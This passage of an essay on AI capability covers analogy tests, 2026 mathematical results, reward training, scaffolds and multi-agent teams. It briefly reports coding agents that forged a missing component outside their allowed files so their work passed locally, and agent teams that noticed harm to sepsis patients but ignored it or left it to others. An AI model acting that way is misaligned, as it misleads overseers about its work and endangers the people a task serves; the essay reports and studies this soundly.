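Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger set of such tests on people and three OpenAI models. They moved between two and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, across all alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with the unfamiliar ones. On the hardest problems all scores were low, including 26% for people and 20% for GPT-4. Lewis and Mitchell also changed the matrix test so that the empty cell could be anywhere in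 the grid. GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, found that children easily applied letter analogies to Greek letters and symbols, but the models of the time did not.

Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To see that m comes two places after v, a solver has to find positions in an unfamiliar list. GPT-4 named the distance between two letters correctly only 10.8% of the time. In the published version of the reply (Webb et al., 2025), GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the problems, while a version that could write and run small programs did about as well as people. It used the programs to look up the positions of letters, without being told to. When the researchers forbade this, it solved 22.5%.

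A drop on altered problems therefore shows that the score depended on something the alteration changed, which may be the analogy itself or a supporting skill. Counting convincingly explains most of the drop for the scrambled alphabet. It explains the drop on the matrices less well, because GPT-4 could say where the empty cell was in all nine positions, and moving the cell doesn't add any counting. GPT-4 probably grasped the relations but depended partly on familiar layouts. The same caution applies to children, since a child may fail a matching task only because she is looking for something else.

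The reply also reports a small success for integration. A trained model had solved about a fifth of the problems, and when given a tool, it reached the human level without further training.

### The same problems in 2026

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave the scrambled-alphabet problems to five models newer than GPT-3 and GPT-4. Each model answered 600 problems with steps of one place in the alphabet and 600 with steps of two.

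| Model | Steps of one place | Steps of two places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People in the earlier study | – | 51.5% |

Long and colleagues report no use of code execution, so GPT-5.4 apparently does without help what GPT-4 could do only with a tool. Those who put compute first would expect this. GPT-5.4 also reasons at some length before it answers. At its lowest reasoning setting, it scored 89% on the one-place problems.

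All five models were trained on enormous amounts of text, presumably including many of the same public web pages, yet their scores on the two-place problems range from 30% to 97%. Access to written culture alone can't explain differences this large.

The exact scores need some caution because the problems have been public since 2023 and may have been in a model's training data. But memorisation wouldn't easily explain why Qwen3.8-27B solved most types of two-place problem but only 3% of those that require repairing a faulty sequence. That 3% may also be too low. When GPT-4 ran programs, it made ten errors on two-place repair problems, and all ten followed a less abstract rule that also fitted the example. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the intended answer.

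### Right answers for other reasons

A model can match people's scores on a reasoning test but reach its answers differently. ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) also asked models to state the rule. OpenAI's o3, which received the grids as numbers and could run programs, got 76% of the grids right, while people, who saw them as pictures, got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people.

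In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because numbers allow shortcuts that pictures don't, and nobody has tested people on the numbers. With pictures instead of numbers, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29%.

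Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles, so no model could have memorised the answers. Each puzzle had ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the downloadable models they tested, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B scored 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid but only 36% on those about "same" and "different", a relation that young children also find hard.

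Research on theory of mind has produced similarly mixed results. *What General Intelligence Requires* cites a broad set of tests in which GPT-4 models did at least as well as people on most tasks, and a study in which performance fell substantially when researchers reworded such problems to make them harder. In both areas, models have learned a lot about relations from text, but this knowledge doesn't always generalise the way a person's does.

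### Whether models only transmit

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans offer another explanation of what models can do. They compare a model with a market price, which condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number. A model condenses a vast amount of text, which people can search, rearrange and restate. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect consulting thousands of earlier applicants.

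On this view, models can't act on a changing world, revise their picture of it or think up new goals as people and other animals do. Culture needs those abilities too, since there would be nothing worth imitating if nobody innovated. The four expect that more data and computing power won't turn a large model into an agent, though they accept that some other artificial system might become one. They also predict that a model will be most accurate in situations common in its training data and least accurate in new ones, which researchers can test.

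Early evidence fitted this view well. In an experiment that Gopnik ran with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, someone had to draw a circle without a compass and could choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. Children and adults usually chose the teapot because they could trace around its base. The language models of 2023 did worse on such problems. In October 2025, a claimed discovery turned out to be transmission. An OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Live in the Future (2026) recounts that Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of these problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print.

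### Mathematics beyond the written record

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős that mathematicians had studied for eight decades. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős proposed that, for any ε above zero, the maximum stays below *n* to the power 1 + ε once *n* is large enough. The model constructed arrangements with more pairs than that. According to OpenAI, the key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. The Decoder quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers as saying he would have accepted the work for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

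Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, thought the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new but had worked "like an amazing mathematician". The model found a new use for existing tools. But Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, suggested that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture. If so, the model did more than pass on the prevailing opinion.

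OpenAI then gave a model about 4,000 open problems, and on 6 October it released results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the 4,000. For 42% of the 372, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples like the one in May, and most of the others proved or disproved general statements.

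OpenAI's October proof of the local smoothing conjecture goes further beyond existing work. The 1991 conjecture is, roughly, that a wave can focus very strongly only for a short time. Human mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The model proved it in every dimension, which also settled two other famous conjectures that follow from it. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, the key to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. The same report describes a computer-checked disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logical problems take to solve. Hundreds of papers had relied on this assumption, so the model contradicted much of the written record on the subject.

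On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with versions in Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs settled a question from the late 1970s about two similar calculations on a table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. A computer can find the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* table in about *n*³ steps, but nobody knew whether a comparable shortcut existed for the permanent. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The models couldn't have found the proofs by searching the literature, because it contained none.

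It isn't always clear how much a model's results depend on unpublished human work. In September OpenAI announced that a model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. If the model did draw on such research, part of its apparent discovery would be knowledge transmitted from people.

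The results of 2026 refute the claim that models can only pass on what people already know, but they don't refute everything in the cultural-technology view. The models worked with concepts that mathematicians had built up over centuries, and people chose the problems. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), Farrell and Shalizi still considered it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. A system can discover a proof without choosing its own goals, so the new mathematics is little evidence against that part of their position.

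### How reward goes beyond imitation

The view of models as condensed text best describes the first stage of training, when a network learns to predict what people wrote. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model writes many attempts of its own, and a program scores each one. A common method weights each attempt by *r* − *b*, where *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *b* is the average score on that problem. Training then makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

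Suppose the model solves a problem in two of 16 attempts. The average score is 0.125, so each success gets a weight of 0.875 and each failure a weight of −0.125. Training then strengthens the two successful lines of reasoning, which no human wrote. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used this kind of training on a model that had learned only to predict text, without giving it worked solutions to copy. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

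Imitation still provides the starting point, because a model that never succeeds gives reward training nothing to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has only about a 10% chance of solving it in 100 attempts. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models without reward training could solve at least as many problems as models with it, given enough attempts at each. They concluded that the reward training of the time mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach.

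Even so, making good steps more frequent can lead to discoveries. If a proof needs 40 correct choices in a row, a model that makes each choice correctly half the time will complete it about once in a trillion attempts. A model that chooses correctly 95% of the time will complete it about once in eight. The better model may not have any new kinds of step, yet it can find proofs that the other would never reach in practice.

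Reward can also bring out habits that look cultural. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe reasoning models that argue with themselves, raising objections and reconciling different points of view. Developers rewarded only correct answers, yet the models came to do this more. Accuracy improved when the researchers deliberately encouraged it. The paper takes this as a sign that good reasoning is social, even within a single mind. But the models had already been trained on many human arguments, so reward may have selected a cultural habit rather than created one.

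This kind of training depends on a reliable check. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University, in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), attributes companies' interest in mathematics to a growing belief that general intelligence requires both the insights of machine learning and mathematical precision. A model joined to a proof checker is an integrated system in this sense, but the checker can also help train a better model, so integration and compute support each other.

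### Knowledge that builds up among artificial agents

If culture made humans capable, artificial agents might benefit from a culture of their own. Jonathan Cook and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) with agents that learned by trial and reward. In one task, the agents had to discover the order in which to visit coloured goals on a grid. In another, they had to find a short route through a set of cities. Each agent could watch one from the previous generation for part of its life, but it also had to act alone. Performance improved over the generations, and these agents did better than others that had the same total experience in a single lifetime.

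The improvement depended on a balance between watching others and exploring alone. This agrees with the 2018 simulation of brains and culture, in which copying was useless until someone had found something worth copying. Cook's agents had no human text, so written culture isn't necessary for accumulation. But the tasks were tiny and had a best possible solution, and once the agents found it there was nothing left to accumulate.

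Language models can pass on advice in words. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of them play a game in which a player could give up some resources so that another would receive twice as much. The more successful half survived each generation, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before forming their own. Groups of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, though their results varied between runs. Groups of OpenAI's GPT-4o did not become more generous. So whether the same cultural process produces progress depends on the learners and on chance.

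Information passed along without selection can drift. Jérémy Perez and colleagues had a chain of models repeatedly rewrite a text, as in the telephone game. Properties such as the text's length and tone tended to move towards particular values, and more strongly when the instructions gave the models more freedom. People improved the wheel on the sloping rail because they kept what worked. A chain that only rewrites doesn't check whether each version is better, so it can accumulate errors and biases instead of knowledge.

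These experiments date from 2024 and used models that are weak by current standards. Evans and colleagues expect much more from present-day agents, which can copy themselves, divide a task and recombine the results. They describe language models as Tomasello's cultural ratchet "made computationally active". Evans also co-wrote the paper on cultural technologies a year earlier, and the two positions are more compatible than they look. A store of human culture may not be an agent by itself, but agents that draw on it and test their own ideas could add to it.

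### Culture and compute arrived together

The success of language models doesn't show whether culture or computing power contributed more, because developers have increased text and compute together. Farrell and his colleagues attribute the success mainly to libraries, the Web and the work of many thousands of people, and consider the algorithms less important. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods that exploit computing power eventually outperform those that rely on built-in human knowledge.

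Developers could hardly avoid this, because twice as much text for the same network also means twice as much training compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described the average error of a network with *N* parameters, trained on *D* tokens, as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Here *E* is the error that remains however large the network and its training text become. A larger network reduces only the middle term, and more text reduces only the last. The estimated exponents are about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, so ten times the parameters or ten times the text roughly halves the corresponding term. More of one cannot make up for a severe shortage of the other. The formula describes how well a network predicts text, though, and relational reasoning may not improve at the same rate.

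Comparing models from the same family comes closer to separating the two factors, since developers usually train such models on similar text. On the new ConceptARC puzzles, Qwen3.5-9B got 33% of the grids right and Qwen3.5-27B, with three times as many parameters, got 63%. A larger network seems to gain much more from roughly the same culture. But the older Qwen3-32B, which is larger than either, got only 10.5%, so size isn't the only factor. The Qwen3.5 models probably benefited from better training methods or data.

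Mondorf and colleagues also trained two networks from scratch on generated puzzles, without any human text. One of them, VARC, got 18% right, more than Qwen3-32B. Practice can therefore replace broad training on human text for a narrow relational task, though a network trained this way can't explain what an uncle is. The training still depended on culture, because people designed the puzzles around human concepts.

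A cleaner experiment would remove only one kind of relation from the training text. Researchers could delete every passage that explains or uses kinship terms, train networks of several sizes on the rest, and then teach each one the word "uncle" with a few sentences. If all sizes failed before the lesson and succeeded after it, missing knowledge would be the better explanation. If only the large networks could use the lesson to work out who is a cousin, capacity would matter as well. To test discovery, researchers could train networks only on text from before a major scientific advance, give them the observations that led to it, and see how large a network must be to make the advance.

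## Systems assembled from existing parts

Engineers combined separate abilities in single systems long before machines had absorbed much human culture. Those systems give some idea of what integration can do without cultural knowledge. Present-day agents provide a better test, because researchers can keep a capable language model fixed and change only the software around it.

### Cognitive architectures

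A cognitive architecture is a program that supplies general machinery for thinking, such as memories and ways of choosing and learning. Programmers then add knowledge for particular tasks. Soar, one of the oldest, dates from the early 1980s. According to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022), Soar's working memory holds the current situation and goals. Three long-term memories hold skills (as if-then rules), facts and past experiences, and a separate system handles images and space.

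Laird shows how these parts work together on a small task. Someone asks the agent to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when it last saw the sister of the person the new word names. Rules interpret the request, and the spatial system rotates the image so that it reads "MOM". The memory for facts identifies the mother's sister, and the memory for experiences retrieves when the agent last saw her.

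The parts also help one another learn. When Soar's rules don't determine what to do next, Soar treats the choice as a new problem, which it may solve by recalling a similar episode or simulating the outcome. It then stores the solution as a new rule, so next time it can act at once.

In 1997, a Soar program flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in a 48-hour military simulation. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) calls the program's innovation "primarily a matter of scale and integration". But when Laird rated Soar on 15 capabilities of a human-like agent, he gave it eight full passes, five partial passes and two failures. The failures were for a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. After 40 years of work, he felt that essential elements were still missing. He suspected that researchers had taken success on a few tasks as proof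 of a general capability. He also noted that Soar agents couldn't get far in learning new abstract concepts without close human guidance.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2012) centres his theory on integration, arguing in *CogPrime* that AI mainly lacks "cognitive synergy", in which different components help each other past their bottlenecks. His design combines probabilistic logic for facts, an evolutionary search for useful programs, a system that allocates attention, a simulator for imagined events and a neural network for perception. If someone asks the agent to surprise Bob by building something out of blocks, the evolutionary search proposes building procedures, the simulator tries them out, and the agent keeps those most likely to surprise him.

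In 2007 and 2008 Goertzel's group used an early version to control virtual dogs, which learned behaviours by imitation and reward and answered simple commands. Goertzel says they didn't come close to the intelligence of real dogs. Programmers had built only part of CogPrime when he described it, so its modest results don't refute the full design. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version, which the group redesigned from the ground up, partly so that it could run on a larger scale. In that paper, Goertzel recalls wondering whether his systems of the early 1990s had no practical use because they were too small or because they were fundamentally wrong. The size of the human brain made him think scale might be essential.

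These projects integrated many components but contained very little culturally transmitted knowledge. Soar's memories could hold tens of millions of items, but it had no way to take in the contents of a library. A supporter of the cultural-knowledge argument can therefore say that language models now supply what the old architectures lacked. That is plausible, since common-sense knowledge is one of Laird's two failures. However, the old systems also had far less computing power, so their history doesn't show which shortage held them back.

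### One task, step by step

A present-day agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which many researchers call a harness. The model only produces text. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold's work into six jobs: turning raw output into something the model can read, assembling the prompt, deciding when to continue or retry, carrying out actions, saving notes, and enforcing limits and checks.

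*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of 642 programming tasks from real projects, includes one in which an agent has to extend a program so that it lists the applications installed on a Mac. Some applications have no readable name. For these, the program should use the name of the application's folder without its ending, so that "Sample.app" becomes "Sample". An agent might proceed like this:

1. The scaffold gives the model the instructions, a list of tools and the rules for using them.
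2. The model writes a command that searches the project for the relevant code. The scaffold checks that it allows the command, runs it and adds the result to the prompt.
3. The model writes new code, which the scaffold saves in the right file.
4. The model asks for a test. The test shows that the program has listed an error message as the name of an application, so the model corrects the code and tests it again.
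5. If the record of the work grows too long for the model to read, the scaffold replaces older parts with a summary. The model can also save notes in a file and read them later.
6. The scaffold may ask another agent to review the changes. This can be the same model with a different prompt.
7. When the model stops, a separate program applies its changes to a clean copy of the project and runs tests that the agent has never seen.

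The clean copy matters because some agents could not download a component they needed, so they forged one outside the files they were supposed to change. Their solutions worked on the agents' own machines but failed on the clean copy.

In the benchmark's first version, the instructions didn't mention the folder name, and no system solved the task. After the instructions were revised to include the missing rule, all five systems tested succeeded. The agents needed to be told this arbitrary convention, because they couldn't have guessed it even with a larger model or a better scaffold.

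### Changing the scaffold but not the model

To measure the effect of the scaffold, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three downloadable models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks. The mini-swe-agent scaffold has a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, have no such limit and add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

GLM-5.3 solved between 95.6% and 96.6% of the tasks, Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%, and Inkling between 84.1% and 91.6%. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for differences between models and 0.3% for differences between scaffolds.

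A better scaffold can't raise scores much when they are already near 100%, so the 51 hardest tasks are more informative. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them depending on the scaffold, and Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45. Inkling, the weakest of the three, solved 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode. With mini-swe-agent as the scaffold for all of them, five models solved between 27 and 45. The scaffold mattered a good deal for the weaker model and little for the stronger ones, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

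Older results show larger effects. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores for several models and scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, an earlier set of programming tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) adds a comparison on the original SWE-bench Pro.

| Benchmark | Kept the same | Changed | Score | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
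| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o | Scaffold: SWE-agent to Agentless | 23.2% to 38.8% | 15.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Scaffold: standard to Claude Code | 45.9% to 55.4% | 9.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Inkling | Scaffold: Pi to OpenCode | 84.1% to 91.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Kimi K3 | Scaffold: Pi to OpenCode | 96.0% to 97.7% | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent with tools | Model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 | 49.0% to 73.2% | 24.2 |
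| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | Model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 52.8% to 76.8% | 24.0 |

In these examples, a newer model helped more than a different scaffold, even though Anthropic released the models in each pair less than a year apart. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because a newer model may also benefit from better data, better training methods and more practice with tools.

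The scaffold comparisons also do not measure the full value of integration. Every scaffold in the table already lets the model read files and run code, so the comparisons show only how much one working scaffold improves on another. Adding an ability the model lacks can have a much larger effect. For example, GPT-4 became able to solve scrambled-alphabet puzzles once it could run small programs.

Some reports describe much larger differences between scaffolds, including one of nearly 48 percentage points for a single model on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Small samples and bugs may explain part of such differences. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested models as customer-service agents for a shop. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's average from 0.667 to 0.400, a difference of four of the 15 tasks. When the researchers repeated one test of another model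 without changing anything, its average rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) also found that agents often run into bugs in the scaffold or the benchmark, so a large difference may come from a faulty scaffold rather than an especially good one.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared general scaffolds with one designed for CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers. The specialised scaffold did better in nine of 12 runs. Such a scaffold is useful to someone who needs this job done, but its results are weaker evidence about AGI because its designers had already worked out part of how to do the task.

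No single scaffold seems to be best for every model, either. Zhang and colleagues combined four scaffolds with four models and found that the scaffolds' ranking changed with the model and the benchmark, although OpenCode did best overall. A scaffold helps only if the model has learned to use it well.

Scaffolds often affect token use more than success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that the choice of scaffold could change token use per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model differed by at most eight percentage points. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent. Halving the tokens lets a developer make twice as many attempts with the same compute, so a scaffold can partly substitute for hardware even if it doesn't raise the score.

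More elaborate systems can cost more or less than a single strong model. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) describes a system with a planner, a worker and a reviewer. It cost $2.17 per task on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, compared with $0.82 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and $5.14 for OpenAI's Sol Ultra. On drug discovery questions, it cost $6.54 per question, compared with $2.80 for GPT-5.5. Because the systems use different models, these overall costs don't isolate what the extra roles contribute.

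### Two enormous proofs

The most impressive results of integration in 2026 came from teams of agents that translated known mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean. In August, dozens of Claude agents produced a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, but mathematicians expected the translation to take years because a Lean proof must include every step that a human reader would fill in.

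Anthropic reports that the work took 11 days. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave occasional brief directions about which part to do next. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. They produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem.

In the first attempts, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic gave them Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his colleagues had built at Columbia University. It keeps a graph of theorem statements, linked by their dependencies. Suppose theorem C follows from A and B. Once the graph contains exact statements of all three, one agent can prove C assuming A and B, while two others prove A and B. No agent has to keep track of the whole project, because the graph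 shows what remains to be done. Each theorem also has a description in ordinary language, which lets agents find and reuse earlier work.

This strongly supports the view that organisation can be the bottleneck. The agents had enough mathematical ability to write the proofs, but could not complete the project until they had a better way to coordinate. Still, the project was not a controlled experiment, and nobody has shown that a much weaker model could have done the same with Prove2Me. Anthropic used a model roughly as capable as its Fable 5.1.

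In October, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked version of an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean. They found 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published record.

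Axiom's project involved more human direction than Anthropic's. Its website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people and includes the initial plan of the proof they gave the agents.

Both projects fit the cultural-knowledge argument well. The agents started from arguments that people had developed over decades or centuries, and most of their work was assembling them. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to put Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, says we learn nothing new about mathematics from the result but a lot about what formalisation can do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

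But mathematics in Lean is unusually easy to divide among agents. Once they have agreed on exact statements, Lean rejects any faulty proof before others build on it. Few organisations can check their work this reliably. If one in 1,000 of the 29,500 theorems had contained an unnoticed mistake, the final proof would have contained about 30 mistakes, any of which could have invalidated it.

### When a team does worse than one agent

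Teams of agents can also behave worse than a single agent running on the same model. For one experiment in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500.

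No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

A $1,000 limit would cover treatment for only 14 patients, at most half of those with sepsis. The agents therefore had to decide how far to put safety before cost.

A single agent running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview chose much safer programs than a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents running on the same model. The team's programs caught sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, so the size of the gap doesn't depend simply on how capable a model is.

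Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one module, and nobody took responsibility for the safety of the whole program. Agents in teams were less likely to check for harm and, when they noticed it, more likely to ignore it or leave it to others. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

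This experiment measures the choice between two conflicting goals rather than the ability to do the work. A team that missed more sepsis cases also spent less money. But this kind of failure is still a concern for anyone who hopes to build AGI by connecting capable agents, because each agent may do its part well while the system makes a decision that none of them would have made alone.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents that served different people. In one test, four to 16 researchers, each with jobs of varying importance, shared a limited compute budget. When one agent served everyone, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value. When each researcher had a separate agent, it achieved 30% if the agents could send messages and 7% if they couldn't. With one OpenAI model, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25% as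 the groups grew from four to 16 agents.

In a simulated clinic that had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, agents running on Opus 5 did better without direct messages. They could still read shared patient notes, and they successfully booked 81.0% of patients, compared with 69.5% for agents that could message each other. Clear instructions about booking urgent patients raised the messaging teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a single agent that handled all the patients.

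The comparison isn't quite fair to the teams, because the single agent received everyone's request and didn't have to find out what others wanted. But the remedies show that missing information was only part of the problem. Adding a team leader also helped in the compute test, and with a leader, teams of four and eight could outperform the single agent.

Exact copies of a good decision-maker may also all make the same decision when the group needs them to differ. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) demonstrates this with groups of nine agents that had to choose between two resources, A and B. A group could complete eight jobs if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. When the researchers put the same number in all nine prompts, 17 of 24 groups running on OpenAI's Sol sent every request to A and completed only six jobs.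 The researchers then distributed the same numbers so that each agent in a group had a different one. Nearly the same share of agents chose A overall, but nine of the 24 groups now completed all eight jobs. The result is a small example of the uniformity that worried Henrich.

### Organisation or better models

Evans and colleagues see social organisation as the main route to more powerful AI. They argue that past leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds rather than from better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member lived. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. In the same way, they expect intelligence to grow "like a city" as people and agents form larger institutions. The members of such institutions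 must be able to fill defined roles, as a judge and a jury do in court.

The history is less one-sided than this account suggests. The paper's first example is that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, but according to the hypothesis it draws on, brains grew too. Social organisation explains more about the period since the invention of writing, when institutions changed far more than brains did.

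In the 2026 experiments, defined roles fixed several failures that chats and reviews had not, which supports one part of the argument. But the experiments count against any simple version of it in which adding agents makes a system more intelligent. Paliskara and colleagues cite a study of 260 configurations in which coordination reduced accuracy on tasks where each step depends on the last, and another study in which a single agent often matched a team of identical ones.

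People who put compute first expect models to absorb what scaffolds now do. Developers can write a scaffold that makes a weak model plan, test its work and try again. They can then train the model inside the scaffold, rewarding successful runs, until it does these things without the scaffold's instructions. The internal debates that Evans and colleagues describe in reasoning models look like an example, because developers once had to set up several agents to get such a debate.

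There is some evidence for absorption. The survey of scaffolds found that simple ones with well-chosen tools do nearly as well as elaborate ones, and GPT-5.4 now solves the scrambled-alphabet puzzles without running programs. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. If absorption is general, stronger models should depend less on the choice of scaffold. They did when the pass mark was 80%. The correlation between a model's average score and how much its results varied across scaffolds was −0.73. But when only a perfect score counted, the correlation was +0.16, which is not evidence of absorption. Getting a task completely right may still depend on details that a strong model can't work out for itself.

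Some of a scaffold's work can't move into the model. A model can learn to test its code, but it can't know the result without running the test. It also needs access to files that have changed since its training, and an outside program to stop it from doing what its users have forbidden. In these cases the scaffold connects the model to the world and limits what it can do there, so the scaffold may become more important as models become more capable.

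Other parts seem to become unnecessary for old tasks and necessary again for harder ones. By 2026 a model with one command-line tool could solve most programming tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, but dozens of similar agents still needed a shared graph to finish a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Giving a later model the same theorem without the graph, the finished proof or any training on that proof would directly test whether the model had absorbed the graph's function. If its agents completed the proof, they would have learned to organise themselves. If they were much better at mathematics but still lost track of the work, larger training runs would not have supplied the organisation that Prove2Me did.

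## Whether a component is still missing

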